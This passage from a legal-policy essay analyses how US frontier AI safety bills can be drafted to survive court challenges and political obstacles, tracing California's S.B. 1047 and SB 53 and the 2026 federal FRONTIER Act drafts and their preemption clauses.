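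The major questions doctrine is most dangerous to improvised measures like the Fable 5 order. In February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court held that an emergency powers law did not let the President impose tariffs. Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine, and the dissenters argued that it shouldn't apply to foreign affairs, so it is hard to predict how the Court would treat an export order that in effect shuts down a domestic product. Congress can avoid the question in a new statute by writing "The Secretary may prohibit the training of a frontier model." Relying on a phrase like "any other necessary action", as in the 2024 model licensing bill, would leave the statute open to challenge under the doctrine.

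**Agency interpretation** is a smaller problem that will come up more often. For 40 years courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so a judge now decides what the statute means. If the Department of Energy decided that data centers train models "at scale" when they hold 5,000 chips, a judge who thought the words meant 50,000 could overrule it. Under *Loper Bright*, however, Congress may still authorize an agency to define a term, so the drafter only has to write "at scale, as the Secretary defines by rule", with some limits on the definition. Courts still defer more to agencies on facts. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Court told judges to respect an agency's technical judgments in environmental reviews, and the same deference would help an AI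 agency defend its test results.

### Code, weights and safety reports as speech

Under the First Amendment, courts are especially wary of **prior restraint**, which makes people get permission before they speak. In the 1990s the government required a license to publish encryption software on the internet, and the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that his source code was protected expression and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint. The ruling never became binding precedent, because the court withdrew it to rehear the case and the government loosened its rules before the rehearing.

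Developers of open-weight models would rely on *Bernstein* to challenge any law that requires a license to publish weights. Their argument is weaker than Bernstein's because people don't read weights to learn a developer's ideas, as programmers read source code to learn how a method works. Later courts have also allowed regulation of what code does when someone runs it. But researchers do share weights so that others can study them, and appeals courts do not seem to have ruled on the question.

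The government would probably point to *TikTok v. Garland*. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or close it in the United States. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied, then accepted the government's national security reasons under a moderately strict test.

A licensing law is more likely to survive a court challenge if it regulates acts. "A person may not operate a frontier model without a license" is safer than "A person may not publish", although it does not solve the copying problem. If the law has to cover publication, courts expect the safeguards from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case that required the censor to decide quickly, go to court itself and carry the burden of proof. Those requirements conflict with a rule that treats the agency's silence as a refusal. A drafter could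 keep that rule for running models and use the *Freedman* procedure for publishing them.

Restrictions on research, such as those in MIRI's draft treaty, would be the most vulnerable to challenge in court. In 1979 the government won a temporary order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case months later, after other publications had printed similar information. It would struggle to suppress a paper on more efficient AI training, which is less obviously dangerous than the design of a hydrogen bomb.

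Disclosure laws carry a milder risk. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, because the reports forced them to express opinions on contested subjects. A company could make the same objection to a duty to explain which AI risks are "catastrophic", but a duty to publish which tests it ran and their results would be much harder to challenge.

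### Inspections, fines and the head of the agency

In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city rule that required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand. A business must normally have a chance to take its objections to a neutral official before it faces a penalty for refusing. Closely regulated industries are an exception, but the Court noted that it had recognized only four: alcohol, firearms, mining and car junkyards. Frontier AI has almost no history of regulation, so a court might strike down a clause that lets inspectors enter a data center whenever they like.

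The law should let the agency obtain a warrant from a judge within hours, without notifying the company and on a lower standard than the police need. Inspectors could still enter without a warrant in an emergency. Making inspection a condition of a license would also help, though a court might rule that Congress can't create a closely regulated industry merely by declaring one.

Letting an agency impose fines itself may violate the right to a jury trial. For years the Securities and Exchange Commission could bring a fraud case before its own judges. *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) held that a person it accuses of fraud has a right to a jury in federal court if the agency seeks a civil fine. A 1977 case lets agencies fine employers without a jury for breaking workplace safety rules, which have no counterpart in the common law. AI safety duties look more like workplace safety rules than fraud, but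 a developer could argue that they resemble negligence, which juries have traditionally decided. Appeals courts split on a similar question in 2025, when one threw out a $57 million fine that the Federal Communications Commission had imposed on AT&T and others upheld fines against its competitors. The Supreme Court then took up the issue, and a drafter who wants the agency to impose fines itself should start with that decision. A statute can avoid the problem by requiring the agency to seek fines in federal district court. This takes longer, but the delay matters less because *Jarkesy* concerned fines, and an agency can still order a company to stop without a jury.

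**The head of the agency** may be impossible to protect from dismissal by the President. In 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor*, the Supreme Court let Congress forbid the President to fire members of a commission without good cause. In 2020 it refused to extend that protection to the director of an agency led by one person. In May 2025, in *Trump v. Wilcox*, it let President Trump keep two dismissed officials out of office while their lawsuits continued. In December 2025 it heard *Trump v. Slaughter*, on whether to overrule the 1935 decision. A drafter should assume that a president can dismiss anyone who runs an AI regulator without good cause.

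This weakens the case for a bipartisan commission, because staggered terms would not protect it if the President could fire the members he disliked. The statute can provide some protection in other ways. It can set minimum safety requirements that no official may waive, require a published finding before anyone lifts a restriction, and let states sue if no evidence supports the finding.

Any of these challenges could also leave some developers bound by the law and others free of it. Since *Trump v. CASA* (June 2025), a federal court that blocks a law as unconstitutional can generally protect only the people who sued. If one of five frontier developers won an early order against a moratorium, it could resume training while its competitors waited. An AI moratorium needs a clause like the one Congress used to deal with the timing problem in the TikTok law, which sent all constitutional challenges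 to a single appeals court and set a 165-day deadline to file them.

### Vague crimes and outdated ones

A criminal law is void for **vagueness** if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids or if it lets the police and prosecutors decide for themselves. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes involving a "serious potential risk of physical injury", because judges had to imagine the typical version of each crime and guess how dangerous it was. In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), the Court struck down a similar clause that the government used to deport people.

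The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act's definition of precursor traits is open to this objection. Reason reports that it covers any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. To apply the general phrase, a jury would have to imagine how a technology that doesn't exist yet might develop. The list helps only if it is complete, because if "includes" introduces it, prosecutors could add other traits. *Johnson* left in place the many laws that require a jury to judge the risk in what a defendant actually did, so "operating a system in a way that creates a substantial risk of mass death" would be safer than "could lead to".

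Precise wording brings back the problem of covering new technology. In 1934 Congress defined a machine gun as a weapon that automatically fires more than one shot "by a single function of the trigger". In 2017 a gunman in Las Vegas used bump stocks, attachments that let a rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun by bouncing the trigger against the shooter's finger. The government then banned them by regulation. In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the Supreme Court threw out the ban because the trigger still moved once for every shot, which put the device outside the definition's precise wording.

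*Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) suggests a middle course. Federal law treats a weapon as a firearm if someone can "readily" convert it to shoot, and the Court held that this could cover a kit of parts that a buyer could assemble in about 20 minutes. "Readily" is open-ended, but time, tools and skill give it a measurable meaning. The AI bill's sponsors used a comparable phrase, "can easily be modified to exhibit", in their September 3 summary. They could restore it and add the limits "by a person with ordinary skill in the field, in less than 30 days and at a cost below $1 million."

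Congress could also keep the broad definition but make it a crime only to disobey a notice:

"If the Department finds that a system is covered, it shall notify the developer in writing. A person who knowingly continues to train or operate the system after receiving the notice commits an offense."

Nobody could claim not to know what the law required, and the Department could apply the definition to designs that Congress had never heard of. A developer would still need a quick way to challenge a mistaken notice in court. However, a company could build a superintelligence without committing this crime if it stopped when the notice arrived. The clause therefore depends on inspectors finding the system in time, and anyone who hides a training run from them should face prison even without a notice.

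## Revising the goal when the text will not work

A criminal ban that applies only after a written notice protects the public less but is more likely to hold up in court. Drafters make many tradeoffs like this. A sponsor who accepts them one at a time, each for a good reason, can end up with a law that no longer prevents the harm it was written to prevent.

### Finding the obstacle

A drafter whose text fails should find out why before changing anything, because the wrong fix can weaken a bill without making it work. Most problems in frontier AI bills come from one of five obstacles.

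| Obstacle | How to recognize it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The words are unclear | Two lawyers agree on the facts but disagree about whether the law applies | Redefine the term |
| Nobody can measure the facts | The lawyers agree on what the law means, but no test shows whether a system breaks it | Use a proxy, or choose an instrument that doesn't need the test yet |
| No institution can do the job | A test exists, but no agency can run it in time | Delegate the work to a body that can, or phase the duty in |
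| A court would strike it down | A precedent rules out this way of reaching the goal | Change the instrument, or narrow the clause |
| The votes are missing | Opponents can't name any wording they would accept | Give up part of the aim, or wait |

The phrase "at scale" in Sanders's data center bill is unclear, but a one-line definition would fix it. A better definition wouldn't fix "loss of control", because the problem is how to measure it. The drafter needs either a proxy, such as training compute, or a moratorium.

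Some remedies create new obstacles. If the bill lets an agency define a term, a company may argue in court that Congress delegated too much. If it phases a duty in over three years, the next government can cancel the duty before it starts. The drafter therefore has to go through the table again after each change.

Opponents usually describe their objection to a bill as a technical defect, so its sponsor can mistake a lack of votes for a drafting problem. The sponsor can check by asking an opponent to write the amendment that would win their vote. If the sponsor accepts the amendment and the opponent then finds another defect, more redrafting probably won't help.

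### Telling a repair from a dilution

Before negotiations start, the sponsor should write a short story about each harm the bill is meant to prevent. One might read, "A company's tests show that its new model can help a novice make a nerve agent. The company releases it anyway." After every revision, someone should check what the new text would do in each story, assuming that every company obeys the law to the letter. In this example, the law might forbid the release, let the government stop it, merely make the company disclose the test results, or do nothing.

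A change is a repair if every story comes out at least as well as before, and a dilution if any story comes out worse. Writing 10^26 out in words is a repair. When Sanders and Casar dropped "match" from their definition of superintelligence in September, their performance test stopped covering a system that does most work only as well as people do. The Center for AI Policy's 2025 rewrite apparently dropped the license for training, so a company could train a dangerous model and use it internally.

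A sponsor may reasonably accept a weaker text in return for votes, and the test shows what the sponsor gave up for them. But the test works only if nobody edits the stories along the way, and a sponsor who wants to announce a victory will be tempted to drop the ones that the new text fails.

### From S.B. 1047 to SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced S.B. 1047 in California in February 2024. The version the legislature passed that August required a developer to have reasonable protection against theft, a written safety plan and the ability to shut the model down completely before training a model that would cost over $100 million and use more than 10^26 operations. The developer then had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as a weapon that causes mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that does at least $500 million in damage.

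The bill's central clause barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation. Developers also had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Cloud companies had to identify any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

Wiener had already softened the bill that month, partly in response to a letter from Anthropic. The main amendments addressed different obstacles:

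- He removed the Frontier Model Division, a proposed new agency, and gave the job of updating the threshold to a nine-member board. This dealt with complaints about a costly new institution.
- He replaced criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones for developers who lied in their safety statements. Lying was still illegal, so this was close to a pure repair.
- He required developers to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. Nobody knew how to measure safety well enough to give the assurance. But a company that took every customary precaution and still had a dangerous model would have found it easier to defend itself.
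- He limited civil penalties for breaking the safety duties to cases where someone had suffered harm or there was an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could still ask a court to order a company to comply. But a company that skipped its safety tests and got lucky would have paid nothing, which makes this the clearest dilution of the four.

Anthropic then said that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. Google, Meta and OpenAI still opposed it, as did the former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it.

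Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He argued in his veto message that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards even to basic functions, regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He wrote that any regulation should rest on empirical evidence about how AI systems were developing.

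At Newsom's request, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley then led a group that produced a report (Bommasani et al.). Li had publicly opposed S.B. 1047. The final report, published in June 2025, endorsed no bill but supported disclosure, outside assessment, incident reporting and whistleblower protections.

Wiener had introduced SB 53 earlier that year as a much smaller bill, which soon centered on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July he added safety plans and incident reports, citing the group's work. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

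Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing S.B. 1047 don't explain the result very well. If the obstacle had been that the bill covered only large models, a better definition would have fixed it. But SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, so it still covers only large models, and it takes no more account of where people use them. Wiener removed the duties instead, and Newsom signed. This suggests that the main obstacle was getting Newsom's approval, and that he would have accepted almost any definition attached to lighter duties.

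The following stories show what changed between the bill that Newsom vetoed and the law he signed:

| Story | S.B. 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| A developer finds an unreasonable risk that its model will help someone build a biological weapon, and releases it | Forbidden | Allowed if the developer's own plan permits it, but the developer must publish a summary of its assessment |
| A model gets out of control and its developer has no way to shut it down | Forbidden to train a model without a shutdown capability | No shutdown duty |
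| A spy steals a model because security was poor | Developer must have reasonable security, and report the theft if it increases the risk of critical harm | Developer must follow its own security plan, and report the theft only if it leads to death or injury |
| An unknown customer rents enough chips to train a frontier model | Cloud company must identify the customer | No duty on the cloud company |
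| A company ignores its safety plan, but nobody gets hurt and there is no imminent threat | Court order, but no civil penalty | Fine of up to $1 million |
| An engineer warns the state about a catastrophic danger | Protected | Protected |

SB 53 leads to worse outcomes in the first four stories, so it is a dilution in terms of prevention. It leads to a better outcome in the story of the ignored safety plan because its fines don't depend on harm.

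But SB 1047 never became law, so it prevented none of these harms. California's legislature hadn't overridden a governor's veto in more than 40 years. A sponsor in Wiener's position should compare the weaker text with no law as well as with the original bill, and SB 53 is clearly better than no law. New York and Illinois then copied much of SB 53, and Illinois restored the audits that California had dropped.

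### The federal bill from June to November 2026

Congress faced a harder version of the same problem, because its bill would also decide which state laws stay in force. The first of the bill's three versions was the June discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026).

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced | November rewrite |
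|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | Licensed auditors assess large developers every six months | Yearly compliance audit for large developers; licensed assessors also judge the safety practices of very large ones at least every six months | Adds audits on recursive self-improvement |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours; 24 hours to law enforcement for the same emergencies | Expands reporting |
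| Agency powers | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation licenses auditors and writes detailed rules | A new Under Secretary does both; the Commerce Secretary can suspend a model | Press accounts mention no change |
| State laws displaced | Those "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, for three years | "New substantive obligations" on transparency, audits and incident reporting, with no end date | Only those less protective than the federal law |

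In June, preemption drew most of the objections to the draft. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists the AFL-CIO labor federation and the consumer groups Public Citizen and Public Knowledge among the critics, and two software and technology trade associations among the supporters. The leaders of the House Democrats' commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the bill would turn the floor set by state laws into a federal ceiling. In a letter, 203 lawmakers from 42 states warned that the technology industry would use the preemption clause to get state measures struck down in court.

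Bullock points out that no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", which appears in the draft's preemption clause, so courts would have no precedent to follow. Trahan's office confirmed that the clause would displace a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, which has little to do with catastrophes. Bullock considered the draft's safety rules the best federal proposal so far, but thought the preemption clause made the draft as a whole worse than nothing. He recommended that the federal rules on transparency, audits and incidents replace only the state rules on those subjects.

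The draft also posed a problem for the House, because as a single bill it would have gone to as many as eight committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The sponsors split most of it into 11 bills, one for each committee's subject, and put the safety rules in the FRONTIER Act. Splitting the bill doesn't change any of the safety rules, so it looks like a repair. The political drawback is that a member who wanted the workforce provisions no longer has to vote for the safety rules to get them.

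The July text of the FRONTIER Act came close to Bullock's trade by limiting preemption to three subjects, but it also removed the three-year limit. Congress would therefore displace fewer state laws, but permanently. In early December, Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, was still objecting to a three-year preemption that the July text no longer contains.

The word "new" makes Section 9(b) ambiguous. States could not "adopt or enforce" laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers. California could argue that its obligations aren't new, because SB 53 took effect in January 2026. A developer would reply that "enforce" makes sense only if the clause covers existing laws. The July summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets, but a court would start with the text. If Congress wants to displace those laws, it should list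 them in the clause.

Section 9 also seems to block state licensing. Its definition of auditing includes any requirement that a developer get "certification" or "other approval" as a condition of training or releasing a model. But a duty to maintain a shutdown capability, like the one in S.B. 1047, falls under none of the three subjects, so California could argue that it was still free to enact one.

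Several scenarios turn out better under the July draft than under the June draft. Suppose the government learns that a model a company is using internally is about to attack a power grid. The June draft had no separate emergency power. Under Section 8 of July's U.S. House of Representatives text, the Commerce Secretary could immediately suspend the model with a provisional order, which would lapse after 45 days at most. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on a new finding. A developer could request a hearing and would get a decision within 30 days. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could lead to 10 years in prison.

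This power may be broader than it sounds. The bill defines an "imminent catastrophic risk" as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a "foreseeable and material risk" of disaster. Read literally, these definitions could let the Secretary act on a present risk of a disaster several years away. But a court might apply the ordinary meaning of "imminent". A drafter who wants the broader power should therefore remove the word, and one who wants the narrower power should define it as within a set number of days.

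Section 8 would also be the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would discourage another improvised order like the one against Fable 5. But the government could still use export controls if it gave a different reason, such as keeping a model away from foreign military intelligence.

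Other stories come out no better, or worse:

- An auditor finds that a developer's safeguards don't work. The developer must answer in writing within 14 days, and the auditor then gives an opinion on the answer. The bill sets a penalty for not answering, but none for leaving the safeguards as they are. This is a partial repair of the gap that Bullock found in June, since the government would at least know about the refusal and could issue an emergency order if the danger was imminent.
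- A company with $2 billion in revenue writes a poor safety plan and follows it. In June, licensed auditors would have judged whether the plan was good enough. Under the July bill, they do so only for very large developers, and this company's revenue is too low.
- An engineer reports a danger and loses her job. The June draft protected her if she reported a violation of federal law. The July bill has no whistleblower section.
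- A model has a 5% chance of killing 60 people but brings large benefits to millions of users. Both texts measure a developer's precautions by whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An assessor could approve this model.

The bill protects licensed assessors from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they assessed. A victim could sue only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This should keep firms willing to do the work, but it removes liability for carelessness instead of capping it. The main risk for a careless assessor would then be losing its license.

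Trahan's November rewrite would change preemption from a ceiling to a floor, so states could set stricter rules than the federal ones. Lau and colleagues cite Politico's report that the rewrite would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, and that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte. Coverage from the first days of December still doesn't mention a full text.

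The hard part will be defining "more protective", which Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) identifies as an open question. Compare New York's law with the July bill. New York's $3 million fine for a repeat violation is higher than the federal maximum if the violation lasts only a day or two, because the federal maximum is $1 million a day. But the July bill requires developers to report a stolen model even if nobody gets hurt, while New York's does not. If a court compared the two statutes as a whole, it could decide either way. A drafter could avoid this by having the court compare one requirement at a time:

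"A State requirement remains in force if a developer can comply with both it and this Act, and if it covers more developers or incidents, sets an earlier deadline, or imposes a larger penalty than the corresponding requirement of this Act."

Industry groups would probably object that this leaves them with different rules in different states. At a panel on December 1, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, asked for one national standard and warned that conflicting rules cost small businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His association estimates that federal preemption would save the government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue, but Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions about how quickly people would adopt AI.

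At the same panel, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, answered that companies would have a common standard anyway if Congress matched the strongest state protections. He added that courts would already resolve direct conflicts in favor of federal law. That approach would address much of the industry's complaint, but only if the federal rules were as strong as the strictest state's.

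### Utah's "unfixable" bill

Utah's HB 286, sponsored by Fiefia, a Republican and former technology sales manager, is an example of a bill that redrafting could not help. It used the 10^26 threshold, and its heaviest duties applied to developers earning at least $500 million a year. These developers would have had to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. Chatbot companies with at least 1 million monthly users would have needed a plan to protect children if minors were likely to use the chatbot. The bill would also have let whistleblowers sue.

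Most of this was already law in California. A Utah House committee approved the bill without dissent. On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the Republican majority leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast says the bill died in the senate, but Keith reports that Fiefia withdrew it.

The bill's wording was clear enough, companies were already complying with similar duties elsewhere, and Utah had an office to receive the reports. No court had ruled against it. The White House was trying to stop states from passing any such laws, so a longer deadline or a higher threshold would probably have weakened the bill's protections without winning any votes. Fiefia could perhaps have saved the child protection plan by putting it in a separate bill, but that would have meant giving up everything aimed at catastrophic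 risk.

He tried to win the votes instead. In June he beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote, and he plans to bring the bill back in the coming session. If passed as introduced, the FRONTIER Act would probably block the safety plans and incident reports but leave the child protection plan in force. Under Trahan's rewrite, any part more protective than federal law would survive.

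### What the November elections changed

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. Crowell & Moring cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Wiener, who sponsored both California bills, won a House seat and wants independently verified federal safety standards.

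The majority decides which bills get a hearing and a vote. Trahan no longer needs a Republican co-sponsor to get her bill to the House floor, and Democratic leaders can stop a bill that only displaces state laws from getting there. Committee chairs can also issue subpoenas and hold hearings without the president's approval. More ambitious proposals now have a better chance of at least being debated. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed wants to ban both superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until Congress puts safeguards in place.

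Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need 4 Republican votes there to pass one. To override a veto, they would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate if every member voted.

Some Republicans might join them on a narrow bill. All but one senator voted in July 2025 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. In a 2026 survey that Hendrix cites, 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. But given Trump's public support for superintelligence, a sponsor should expect him to veto a ban. Voting to override a president of their own party would be much harder for Republican senators than voting to remove the freeze.

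Trump might still sign a modest safety bill if it gave him something he wanted. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The June draft and the July bill offered something close to that by displacing state laws, while Trahan's rewrite would leave stricter state laws in place. Her change may win over Democrats who opposed the earlier texts, but it removes Trump's best reason to sign.

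The president can also weaken laws without a veto. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the official who runs the FRONTIER Act's program, and Bullock notes that the current Secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally signaled skepticism about AI safety. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Such pressure may work without a ruling. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, and the state replaced it with a weaker one before any court decided the case.

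States can still act. Democrats will hold 30 governorships, six more than before, and will fully control six more state governments. If several of those states copied Illinois's audit requirement, companies would face more sets of rules and might accept a stricter federal law if it replaced them with a single set.

### Full demand or modest law

A sponsor who wants a licensing requirement or a moratorium can publish a bill for it now, knowing it won't pass, or work on a modest law and try to extend it later.

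Publishing the full demand gives allies a text to build on, as El-Sayed built on the Sanders-Casar bill. It exposes drafting mistakes before they can do harm. It also ensures that a draft exists when a crisis changes what is possible, because legislators in a hurry, like those who passed Britain's cloning ban, will probably use whatever text is available. Finally, it preserves the original list of harms, so others can see what a compromise left out.

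An ambitious bill gives opponents time to organize, and they will quote its worst clause for years. Some congressional staff stopped listening when the Center for AI Policy mentioned pausing research. A bill that accidentally outlaws chatbots may make it easier to dismiss a better bill later.

The modest strategy has produced the only frontier AI laws in the United States. It also builds the institutions that stricter laws need. Bullock argues that the federal government will take years to acquire the necessary expertise, so it should start with auditing and reporting even if the first administration does a poor job. However, legislators may treat the modest law as sufficient, or companies may use it to block anything stricter.

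California's experience supports both sides. SB 1047 failed, but it led Newsom to commission the expert report on which Wiener based SB 53. According to Bullock, some of the June draft's transparency provisions copy SB 53 almost word for word. The ambitious bill may therefore have made the modest ones possible, though nobody can know whether a modest bill in 2024 would have achieved the same result a year earlier.

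An invented example shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a modest law would prevent 10% of the harm and a full law 60%, and that the full law would replace the modest one if Congress ever passed it. Let *p* be the chance of getting the full law later if there is no modest law now, and *q* the chance if there is one. Passing the modest law is worth it if

0.6*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*) > 0.6*p*.

If *p* is 20%, *q* only has to stay above 4%, so the modest law is a good choice unless it nearly eliminates the chance of a stricter one. If *p* is 50%, *q* has to stay above 40%. People who think a strong law is likely soon should therefore be more suspicious of a weak one. With the current president in office until January 2029, a low *p* seems more realistic for the next two years, though a disaster could change it suddenly.

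Preemption has a large effect on *q*. A modest federal law with a floor lets states test stricter rules, which Congress can copy later. A ceiling stops those experiments, and one with no end date lasts until Congress repeals it. A sponsor who chooses the modest strategy should give up audits, fines or thresholds before accepting a permanent ceiling, because Congress or the states can restore these provisions later.

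The two strategies can also work together if different people pursue them. Sanders and Casar can keep the full demand in public view while Trahan negotiates a law that might pass. This works as long as the sponsors of the ambitious bill are willing to vote for the modest one, and the sponsors of the modest bill don't claim it solves the whole problem.
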